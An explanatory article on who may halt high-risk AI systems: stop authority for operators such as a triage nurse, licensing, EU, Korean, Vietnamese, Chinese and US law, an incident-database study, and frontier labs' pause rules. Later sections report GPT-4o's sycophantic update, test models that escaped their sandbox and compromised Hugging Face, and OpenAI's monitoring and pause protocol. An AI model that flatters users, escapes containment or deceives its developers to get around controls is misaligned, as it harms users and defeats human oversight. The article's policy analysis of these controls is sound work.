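# Stop authority and professional licensing for the people who operate high-risk AI systems

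## What does it mean to give an AI operator the authority to stop?

Stop authority is a person's recognized power to halt an activity without first getting a superior's permission. California, for example, requires oil refineries to give it to the worker in charge of each processing unit. One proposal would extend it to those who run or supervise AI systems that can seriously harm people if they fail. These operators would have personal authority to halt a system when safety is at risk, and they would need a professional license to do the work. A public regulator would oversee the arrangement. The proposal draws on labor law, safety engineering and the regulation of professions, and some of its main terms, especially "operator" and "license", have different meanings in different settings.

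In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system ranks the patients waiting in the emergency department, and a nurse supervises it on the night shift. One night she sees that the ranking is wrong. The system has placed a man with chest pain below a patient with a sprained wrist, and a feverish, confused woman is eleventh in line. The nurse can move those two up by hand, but the system will keep ranking new arrivals, and she doesn't know how many other patients it has misplaced. Is she allowed to switch it off?

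The technology in the example is close to real products. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, from early 2026, lists reordering an emergency-room queue among the tasks that newer hospital systems are supposed to do with little human input.

### Five powers

People use "stopping" for at least five different powers, and the nurse might have some of them without the others.

An operator might refuse to take part. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, did this when a hospital computer flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, realized that the woman's kidneys could not clear the fluid, and refused. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert. A physician who overheard the argument stepped in and prescribed a drug to raise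 the woman's blood pressure instead. This is Hart's account. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case, and *Incident 1374*, an entry in a public catalog of AI harms called the AI Incident Database, qualifies its description with "reportedly" and "purportedly". A right to refuse covers only what the worker does personally. Someone else may still give the fluids, and the alert system continues to flag other patients.

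Overriding a single output is a similar act and has a similar limit. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the University of California's Davis medical center has said its nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they act "blatantly against standards of care". The center says a nurse with doubts should use her clinical judgment and call the physician. A policy like that clearly allows the night nurse to move her two patients, but it does not settle whether she can turn off the ranking.

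She might instead telephone whoever is in charge of the system and recommend a halt, in which case the system keeps running until that person decides. Or she might have full stop authority and be able to halt it alone. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, in force since 2017, distinguishes these powers. Every employee, including contractors' staff, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm, and may recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit. Only the qualified operator in charge may order a shutdown. The employer must record each shutdown and each recommendation, even if a supervisor ignores the recommendation.

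A launch veto lets an operator block a system before it starts running. In 2023 UC Davis introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked patients' vital signs and sent alerts to nurses. Before the rollout, Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, used a clause in the union contract to request a formal discussion with management. The nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how fast they had to respond to an alert. By her account they got few clear answers, and the rollout went ahead. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over the monitors already in use. Beebe had a right to be consulted but no veto. With a veto, she could have kept the sensors off the ward until somebody answered her questions. But a launch veto would not help a nurse deal with a faulty system that was already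 running.

The last kind of stop is the regulator's order, a public authority's binding instruction to suspend, withdraw or shut down a system. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to the publicly released one returned only on July 1. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the order was an export-control measure and was not based on any law written for stopping AI. Such an order can reach every customer at once, but the officials who issue it are far from the emergency department and depend on someone telling them what happened there.

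Restart authority, the power to decide that a halted system may run again, is separate from all of these. A hospital could let any nurse turn the ranking off but only its chief medical officer turn it back on.

### Who the operator is

In what follows, the operator is the person who runs or supervises an AI system in use, which in the hospital is the nurse. The provider is the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the firm or public body that uses it, here the hospital. One organization can be both provider and deployer. Stanford Health Care and Mount Sinai in New York, for instance, now develop some of their own AI tools.

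European law uses "operator" differently. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, an operator is "a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) treats these six categories as a way to cover every entity that exercises control over an AI system along the supply chain. A deployer can be a natural person, so a self-employed doctor could qualify, but an employed nurse ordinarily would not because she uses the system under the hospital's authority. So when a European text requires "the operator" to take corrective action, the duty falls on the hospital or the manufacturer and gives the nurse no power.

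The drafting history of the EU AI Act added to the confusion. Yesiltuna (2026) traces how "deployer" replaced "user", which in an earlier version also meant the body under whose authority the system runs. Most readers would have taken the user to be the person at the screen. The drafters also departed from their own definition of "operator". Recital 73, part of the explanatory preamble, calls for high-risk systems to be "responsive to the human operator", which plainly means a person. One online edition of the Act nevertheless prints the Article 3 definition next to "operator" in that recital, as if the human operator were an importer or a distributor.

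In the ordinary sense, a "high-risk" AI system is one whose failure can seriously harm health, safety or rights. The Act's legal category is narrower. A system qualifies either through its role in a product that European safety law already covers or because its use is on a list of sensitive uses. Triage of emergency patients is on that list, so the nurse's system is high-risk in both senses. A dangerous system can easily fall outside the legal category, for example when it runs in a country where the Act does not apply.

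### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a stop button settles very little by itself. For any stop, he asks what can technically be halted, who may halt it, what evidence justifies halting it, and whose knowledge counts.

What a person can technically halt depends on where they act. The nurse may be able to close the ranking on her screen. The hospital's technicians may be able to cut its connection to the provider, and the provider may be able to turn the model off for every hospital that uses it. Perez treats the harm a stop can cause as part of the same question. Stopping an escalator is generally safe, but abruptly halting a chemical plant can release the gas the operators wanted to contain. Halting a triage system could resemble either one. If the staff still practice ranking patients by hand, a halt delays them by a few minutes, but if they gave that up a year ago, it leaves a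 full waiting room unranked. The nurse needs a safe state, a condition in which the halted system and its unfinished work cause no further harm. Here that would mean that someone has re-ranked every waiting patient and checked any instructions the system had already sent.

Stop authority defines who may stop what, under what conditions and over whose objection. If a department head's objection can prevent a nurse from halting the system, her authority is much closer to a right to recommend. Operators may also lack the software permissions they need to use the authority they have on paper. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent overheats a connected oven while the only person at home is a child with no account. A nurse whose staff handbook allows her to stop the system is in much the same position if she has no administrator's login.

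Stop authority also needs a trigger, the evidence or event that justifies a stop. Two bad rankings may not be enough. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, estimated for Scientific American that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives. When a tool errs that often in normal use, a single error is weak evidence that it has broken down. Perez illustrates the opposite danger with an assistant that drifts away from its task one reasonable-looking step at a time, so that no single step seems to warrant a halt. Process plants deal with this by setting shutdown thresholds in advance. A hospital could do the same, for example by allowing a halt when a nurse and a physician both reverse the same three rankings within an hour. Any such number would be partly arbitrary, but the nurse would not have to invent a standard during a night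 shift and defend it afterward.

The nurse has seen the patients and the provider understands the model, so each has knowledge relevant to the decision to stop. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that such models never have all the information a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Perez adds that hospitals tend to see the harm before the provider does but cannot inspect the model, so they rely on the provider's account of it. Whose knowledge counts also depends on rank inside the hospital. Hart's objection was based on a catheter that anyone at the bedside could see, but it came across as defiance until a physician took it up. If nobody accepts a nurse's reasons for stopping a system, it will probably be back on within the hour, even if she has full authority to stop it.

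### What a license would attach to

A license is legal permission that a person must have to do a job, and an authority can suspend or revoke it. Certification is proof of competence that the law does not require for the job. Registration puts a person on an official list so that an authority knows who is doing the work, and it need not involve a test of skill. Job titles don't reliably show which of these applies. An American "registered nurse", for example, holds a state license. California's refinery rule requires no state license for a "qualified operator", whom the employer designates after its own training program.

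Much of the argument about "AI licensing" is about licensing models or firms rather than people. Executive Order 14,409, which the US president signed in June 2026, contains a clause refusing to authorize any mandatory licensing requirement for the development of new AI models. It leaves open whether the person supervising a model should need a license. Firms can also need permits, and California suspended Cruise's driverless-taxi permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Chinmayi Sharma, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products, which would not cover the night nurse.

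Licensing the nurse and testing the ranking model guard against different failures. A license would not test the model, and someone who had never learned the model's weaknesses could still supervise it even if it had passed every test.

### Three claims in one proposal

The full proposal therefore makes three claims: individuals who run high-risk AI systems should hold stop authority over them, those individuals should need a license, and a regulator should oversee both, checking that employers respect the authority and that license holders are fit to use it. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, though they support one another. A license offers some assurance against reckless stops, and a regulator could protect an operator whose employer resents a justified stop.

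Giving an operator stop authority doesn't require a license or a new regulator. The hospital could already grant it in a staff policy, and the nurse's existing training might be enough to qualify them. Under the refinery rule, the state requires stop authority and can demand the employer's records of how workers used it, but the employer decides who is qualified. Someone who favors this model accepts public oversight of stop authority but sees no need to license individual operators.

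Licensing can also exist without stop authority, as it already does in nursing. Hart needed a license to work at that bedside, but it gave him no recognized power to turn off the sepsis alerts. Someone could believe that a lone nurse should never be able to shut down triage for a whole department, and still insist that whoever supervises the system pass an exam first. The weakness of this position is that the supervisor is then responsible for a system they cannot stop. Perez calls a person in that position a "liability sponge", a term coined by the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang for someone who takes the blame without having had control.

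Finally, oversight can be limited to firms and products. The June 2026 order went to a company and did not involve any individual operator's authority or license. A supporter of this approach might argue that a regulator can compare reports from many hospitals and notice a fault that looks like bad luck in any one of them. But this takes time because the reports must first be written, sent and read, and the ranking continues in the meantime unless someone inside the hospital has the power to halt it.

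## Who may halt an AI system today, and how often does anyone do so?

From December 2, 2027, EU law is due to require hospital triage systems to have a stop control and an overseer with the authority to do the job. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for triage and other listed uses until that date. Until then, a nurse's power to halt the system's ranking of patients depends on her employer, much as it does in the United States.

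### The duties in the EU AI Act

The *EU AI Act* (2024) puts the first duty on the provider. Under Article 14, the provider of a system that the Act classes as high-risk must supply it in a form that lets its human overseers understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. Paragraph 4(e) adds that overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define. Providers owe all of this only "as appropriate and proportionate". Because the text requires the ability to intervene or interrupt, a provider could also argue that a system with a control for correcting its rankings does not need one for switching it off.

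Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own resources, so in the hospital that person might be the nurse, a physician who works days, or an IT manager who never sees the ward. Neither article requires a license, an exam or a minimum number of training hours.

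Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to stop. A deployer with reason to consider that a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff use it as instructed, must suspend its use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, without undue delay. The Act leaves open whether a hospital has "reason to consider" a risk once a nurse on the night shift has seen enough misplaced patients to worry anyone, or only once she reaches somebody in management. It also does not specify who inside the hospital gives the order to suspend.

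Perez reads Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act as giving the power to halt a system to the overseer the deployer assigns. In his survey of forty AI governance instruments, he found no other binding provision that gives this power to a person who works with the system. There is a decent legal argument for his reading. Article 26(2) calls for overseers to have the authority that oversight requires, and Recital 73 describes an overseer who decides whether, when and how to intervene, or stops the system if it does not perform as intended. If a hospital's overseer has to phone a manager before stopping the system, the overseer arguably lacks that authority, and the hospital would be in breach.

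But the breach would be a matter between the hospital and its regulator. Article 14 sets requirements for how providers build a product, and Article 26 for how deployers staff it. Neither gives the nurse a power she can claim if the hospital has withheld it, and a recital only helps to interpret the articles. The Act also has no provision that specifically protects an overseer from discipline after a stop that proves unnecessary. The EU's general whistleblower rules cover people who report infringements of the Act, which is different from halting a system.

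National law could fill some of this gap. Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better when employers use AI. It also lets them encourage or allow collective agreements that do so. A union could try to bargain for stop authority on that basis, but it would first have to show that halting a system counts as a worker's right under the article.

The Act already gives a single person's refusal legal weight in one situation. A deployer that uses remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either of them can block action by withholding confirmation. The cameras keep matching other faces in the meantime. EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the requirement on the grounds that two checks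 would be disproportionate.

Regulators have separate powers under Article 79. A market surveillance authority can require a firm to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system that presents a risk. The firm has at most 15 working days to comply, which is a long time if the system is used in an emergency department. If the firm doesn't act, the authority can itself restrict or recall the system. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. Perez points out, though, that no public authority may invoke the stop control that Article 14 describes.

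### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, sets the new dates for Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as triage, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

The high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A private hospital that installs a triage system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore use it for years without any obligation to the nurse under either article.

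The amendments also narrow the Act's coverage. Machinery moves to a part of the Act's product list where Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly, so AI-controlled industrial machines will have to be covered by the machinery safety regulation. Workers who use such machines are among those most used to emergency stops. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for certain other regulated products, including medical devices, where existing product law protects people at least as well, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

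Article 4, on AI literacy, is the only training rule in the Act that already applies, and it covers all kinds of AI systems. The 2024 version required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual, which is close to the opposite of licensing individuals. Article 26(2) will require more of overseers once it applies. Until then, a European hospital can meet the Act's training duty by giving staff a course they don't have to pass.

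Official guidance has so far concentrated on which systems count as high-risk, as in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published for comment in May. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts make clear that human involvement does not affect a system's classification, so a hospital can't take its triage software out of the high-risk category because a nurse watches it. When the drafts came out, IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that it was unclear when the Commission would finalize them. The drafts do not settle what "authority" means in Article 26(2), but the Omnibus adds Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

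A European technical standard may have more practical effect, because regulators presume that a provider who follows a recognized standard complies with the law. DIN, the German standards institute, published the English draft of the standard on human oversight in August as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It sets functional requirements for four kinds of intervention: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and moving the system to a safe state. Other clauses cover how quickly a person must react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and tests for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

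All of this could make a stop control more usable, but DIN says the standard is mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service. So it has more to do with whether the nurse has a working stop button than with whether her supervisor may forbid her to press it. Its only clause headed "competency requirements" is for the people who check remote biometric matches.

The public comment period ended on October 7, 2026. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that they would skip the usual formal vote on AI standards if comments were favorable overall, and leave individual objections for the next version. If a nurses' union objected that the safe-state clause was too weak, its objection might have to wait for a second edition.

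### Korea, Vietnam, China and the United States

Other countries' laws also mention stopping AI systems, and some give the government more power to order a stop than European law does. The nurse needs to know whether any of these laws lets the person operating the system stop it.

Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to request that a developer, user or provider activate the shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to, so the request is effectively a regulator's order. A nurse couldn't make such a request, though she might receive one if she counts as someone who "utilizes" the technology. The science minister can only recommend that firms build the shutdown function. Perez doubts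 that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated institution, would work in a real emergency.

Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, requires firms to assign people to manage and oversee "high-impact" AI, but it gives those people no power to stop it. The science minister can order a firm to cease or correct a violation after an investigation. The Act also funds research into how the older law's emergency shutdown might work, about six years after Korea gained the legal power to demand one.

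Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. Perez considers it the most complete national allocation of stop responsibilities in his survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require suspension when necessary. A hospital that deploys the system and a nurse who uses it must record the incident, report it promptly and help with the repair. They are the most likely to notice the harm first, but the duty to halt the system rests with a company that may be in another city. Hospitals have 18 months to make the systems they were already using comply with the law. During that period, the authorities may still suspend a system if they find that it poses a risk of serious harm.

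China's rules mainly cover content and services. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to stop generating and transmitting illegal content, and regulators can order a suspension if a provider refuses to correct the problem. Measures on human-like chatbots, in effect since July 15, 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to keep the records. They also give individual users a small power like a right to refuse, since a provider must promptly end the service for a user who asks to leave, while the chatbot continues for everyone else.

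In the United States, Executive Order 14,409 directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order does not specify who may halt a model after its release. It most firmly instructs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The Commerce Department did not base its June 2026 directive to Anthropic on this order.

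State laws mostly require reporting and disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but give nobody the power to interrupt that model. Thirteen laws in twelve states require companion chatbots to have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the company to end the conversation. California's AI Transparency Act does require a stop, but only over labeling. A provider must revoke a customer's software license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the marks that identify AI-generated content.

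Texas is the only state in this group that links its AI rules to permission to work. Under its 2025 AI law, violators can lose a state license to engage in an activity, on the attorney general's recommendation. The law uses licenses only as a sanction and does not give license holders the power to halt a system.

California's PAUSE Act, which the legislature considered in 2026 but which did not become law, probably came closer than any other American bill to giving power to an operator. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the company would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. The moderator would have had something like restart authority, but only over that conversation. A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt.

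### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez counts seven binding stop requirements among his forty instruments: the EU AI Act, both Korean acts, Vietnam's law, two sets of Chinese measures, and California's labeling law. He includes any provision that lets a public authority order a halt, requires a private party to carry one out, or requires that a system can be halted. Only the provisions in the EU Act, Korea's older act, and Vietnam's law target an AI system in operation. The others suspend a service, stop a flow of content, or end a customer's right to use the software. No instrument specifies who may authorize a restart or on what evidence.

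The total of forty depends partly on how he counts. He lists the thirteen chatbot statutes separately, although they do nearly the same thing. Counting them as one would make the result seven out of 28, or a quarter instead of about a sixth. He also includes voluntary company policies and technical standards, which could never have contained a binding rule.

More important for the nurse's question, the survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. It would also leave out California's refinery rule, which gives stop authority to a qualified operator. The survey therefore supports only the conclusion that laws written specifically for AI almost never give an individual the power to stop a system. Someone who operates an AI system in an aircraft or a chemical plant may have that power under that industry's rules.

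### What happened in 1,213 incidents

The same article contains the largest study so far of whether anyone stops AI systems that cause harm. Perez used the AI Incident Database, which in May 2026 held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. He gave both models the database's summary of each incident and the same set of up to eight news reports or other documents. He then removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

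In 972 of those, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

The private decisions include Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. If an operator halted a system on her own initiative, that would probably also count as a private decision, since there is no separate category for operators. The figures therefore don't show how many of the 241 stops individual operators initiated.

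The 80 percent figure comes from a database of reported harms and near misses, so it doesn't measure how often attempts to stop AI fail. If a nurse turns off a faulty ranking before it hurts anyone, the event will probably never make the news or enter the database. An action also counted as a stop only if it interrupted the harm while it was happening. When a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but this didn't count as a stop because the collision was already over. To count, a stop in a crash or collision would have had to come within seconds.

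### Unused stops and missing ones

Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez coded 340 (35 percent) as cases where somebody could have stopped the system, by pressing a switch or using a legal power, but did not. In the other 632 (65 percent), stopping the system was possible in principle, but nobody had set up a way to do it. Perez coded no incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

He then divided the 632 by what was missing. In 506 the technology existed, but no legal or institutional authority allowed or compelled anyone to use it. In the remaining 126 somebody would have had to build the technology first. The overall split, 80 percent to 20, conceals large differences by type of harm and type of system:

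| Incidents with no stop in place | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By type of system** | | | |
| Non-agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

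In this study, an agentic system is one that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, such as a driverless car or a patrolling robot. Agentic systems were involved in only about a tenth of the 1,213 incidents. They were stopped in 32 percent of those cases, compared with 18 percent for simpler tools.

 

The nurse's ranking system assists a human decision, and among incidents involving such systems, missing authority is slightly more common than missing technology. But the system threatens physical harm, and missing technology dominates among incidents with that type of harm. These groups, with 59 and 64 incidents, are too small to show which problem she was more likely to have.

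The coding behind these figures is more reliable for some questions than for others. Before corrections, the two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91 percent of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80 percent, and on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Perez notes that this measure makes agreement look worse when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. He settled disagreements with rules he had set beforehand and decided some of the hard cases himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

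The models disagreed on 273 of the 972 cases. Much of the disagreement was about whether a stop was unused or missing when a company could have switched off its own system but had no duty to do so. The default was to call the stop available. That works against his argument that authority is usually what's missing, so the figure of 632 may be too low.

Another coding rule has the opposite effect. It automatically treated deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as cases of missing legal authority. Of the 506 cases, Claude cited this rule in 331 and Codex in 322. Both cited it in 249, and neither did in 102. These counts are rough because they come from searching the models' explanations for key phrases, but a large part of the "missing authority" result appears to come from fake videos and similar material.

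### Where an operator's authority could help

Giving individuals stop authority could matter most where people were able to stop a system but lacked permission. A plausible example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that American courts used for years in bail and sentencing decisions despite documented problems with its accuracy and racial skew. Perez finds that no institution had a process for suspending it. A court official with that authority might have suspended it during an investigation.

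Far fewer than 506 incidents fit that description, however. When a stranger makes a deepfake with software on his own computer, there is no conscientious operator who could be given authority to stop it, so the victim needs a law that forces platforms to remove the video. In other incidents too, "missing authority" often means that nobody could compel a company to act, rather than that an employee lacked permission to act. The automatic rule did include a few cases where an insider might have helped, such as the chatbot Grok's posts on X, which the company's own system produced.

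The 340 unused stops are harder to interpret because the study does not separate the possible reasons for them. In some cases, employees may have seen the harm but been afraid to act without approval, and clear authority could have helped them. In others, the people in charge may have noticed nothing or decided that the system was worth its risks.

When agentic systems caused physical harm, authority alone would usually have changed little. In the cases with no stop in place, technology was missing in 22 and authority in two. Some of this coding is debatable, as in a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, and the missing stop was coded as technical because no system could detect that hazard in time. But the driver had a brake pedal and needed no permission to use it, so one could fairly say that a stop was available and went unused.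 More authority would not have helped him under either reading.

Vehicles and robots account for fewer than half of the 51 physical-harm cases with missing technology. Another 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, and most of these concerned self-harm or bad medical advice. Chatbot conversations normally have no human supervisor, so a law that gave operators the power to stop them would first have to require the company to assign one.

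## Who can halt a model inside the company that builds it?

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, senior executives and internal review bodies decide whether to release a model. For the most part, other employees can only raise concerns. The clearest exception is at OpenAI, which published a rule in August 2026 that on-call staff should pause a suspicious training job if they can't clear it within half an hour.

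The nurse's triage system may run on a frontier model, which only the company that controls it can withdraw from every customer. Some models also cause harm during training or testing, before they have customers, and then the company's staff may be the only people who can notice.

### Who decides at each company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The two officers decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and approve any development or release plans that depend on it. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual development and deployment decisions.

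Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects board members, normally learn of the decision afterward. Both must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The trust can also request an outside review, but the policy does not yet require the company to wait for the result.

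Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the tests of a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, then makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before that year's AI summit in Paris. That power covers only releases, and much of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026 happened before release.

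At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases, according to Google (2026). A council of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, works alongside it. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the most severe risks. According to ConductAtlas's summary, a model with a critical capability can go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" approves the argument that it is safe. That term could mean a board committee or a weekly meeting of managers, so it is hard to tell whose objection would count. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section "thin" and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

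### What other employees can do

Anthropic's policy does not give any employee below the company's two decision-makers the authority to halt a training run, a launch or a running model. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, without going through the Responsible Scaling Officer, but a report does not stop anything while the company investigates. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reports, and update the board on such reports every quarter. It also shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and the two decision-makers receive internal criticism of the Risk Report before they approve it.

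Employees also have fewer breaches to report than they once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. An engineer who saw that a safeguard was missing could have pointed to that promise. The February 2026 rewrite commits Anthropic to delay only if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can contain catastrophic risk. Otherwise the company may pause whenever it sees fit, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in April, but it doesn't have to. An engineer with good evidence that a model is too dangerous to keep training may therefore have no breach to report.

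OpenAI's employees can likewise raise concerns about violations. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists "employee escalation" as one way it may learn of a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring, support tickets and calls from the press. Response teams then investigate and contain the problem. Employees who see a model misbehaving can alert people with the power to act, but don't get that power themselves.

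These are formal permissions, and everyday practice is probably looser. Engineers who start a training job can presumably also stop it, since jobs often fail for ordinary reasons. It is less clear whether an engineer may stop another team's job, or keep her own stopped after a director asks her to restart it.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had gone well, but some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch had said that this one felt slightly off. The company had no specific launch test for sycophancy. It released the update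 because of the good results, and later described this as the wrong decision.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also changed its launch process to formally consider problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the user trials looked good.

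The testers' doubts should carry more weight under the new process, but the testers still can't block a launch. A veto would probably have stopped this update, but if testers feel that most updates are slightly off, it would also block many harmless ones. A short hold would have been less drastic. A few days might have been enough to write a test for what bothered the testers, and the delay would have done less damage than releasing a bad update.

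### Astra and the half-hour rule

OpenAI's halt in the summer of 2026 was much broader. In July, models it was testing escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped all jobs on its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access.

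The second stop concerned Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack. On August 7, OpenAI determined from preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the *Preparedness Framework*, and it restricted internal work on the model. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company also voluntarily told the White House that the release would be delayed. By August 18, OpenAI had also imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

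Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI paused any part of its development over safety, and reports that the framework had committed it to do so. The framework's wording is a little softer. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI has to pause only if those safeguards aren't ready.

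OpenAI's August account does not name the officer or committee that ordered either stop. It does show that the company acted when it thought Astra might have crossed the hacking threshold. OpenAI did not confirm that Astra had crossed it until September 1, in *Path to Astra*. In the GPT-4o case, good test results had outweighed an early doubt. One likely reason for the difference is that the hacking threshold and the consequence of crossing it were already in writing, while nobody had written a threshold for sycophancy.

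Even so, OpenAI was still rewriting its 2025 framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In that framework, the company had anticipated a further update before any model reached the Critical level.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took longer to restart jobs than to stop them. It reviewed each job separately to decide whether it could safely resume. Some jobs resumed under new controls, and others needed changes first. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra jobs remained paused until they could move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

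This episode led to the rule about on-call staff. Automated detectors now monitor all of Astra's tool use, as well as training and evaluation jobs in which sufficiently capable models use tools. If the detectors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

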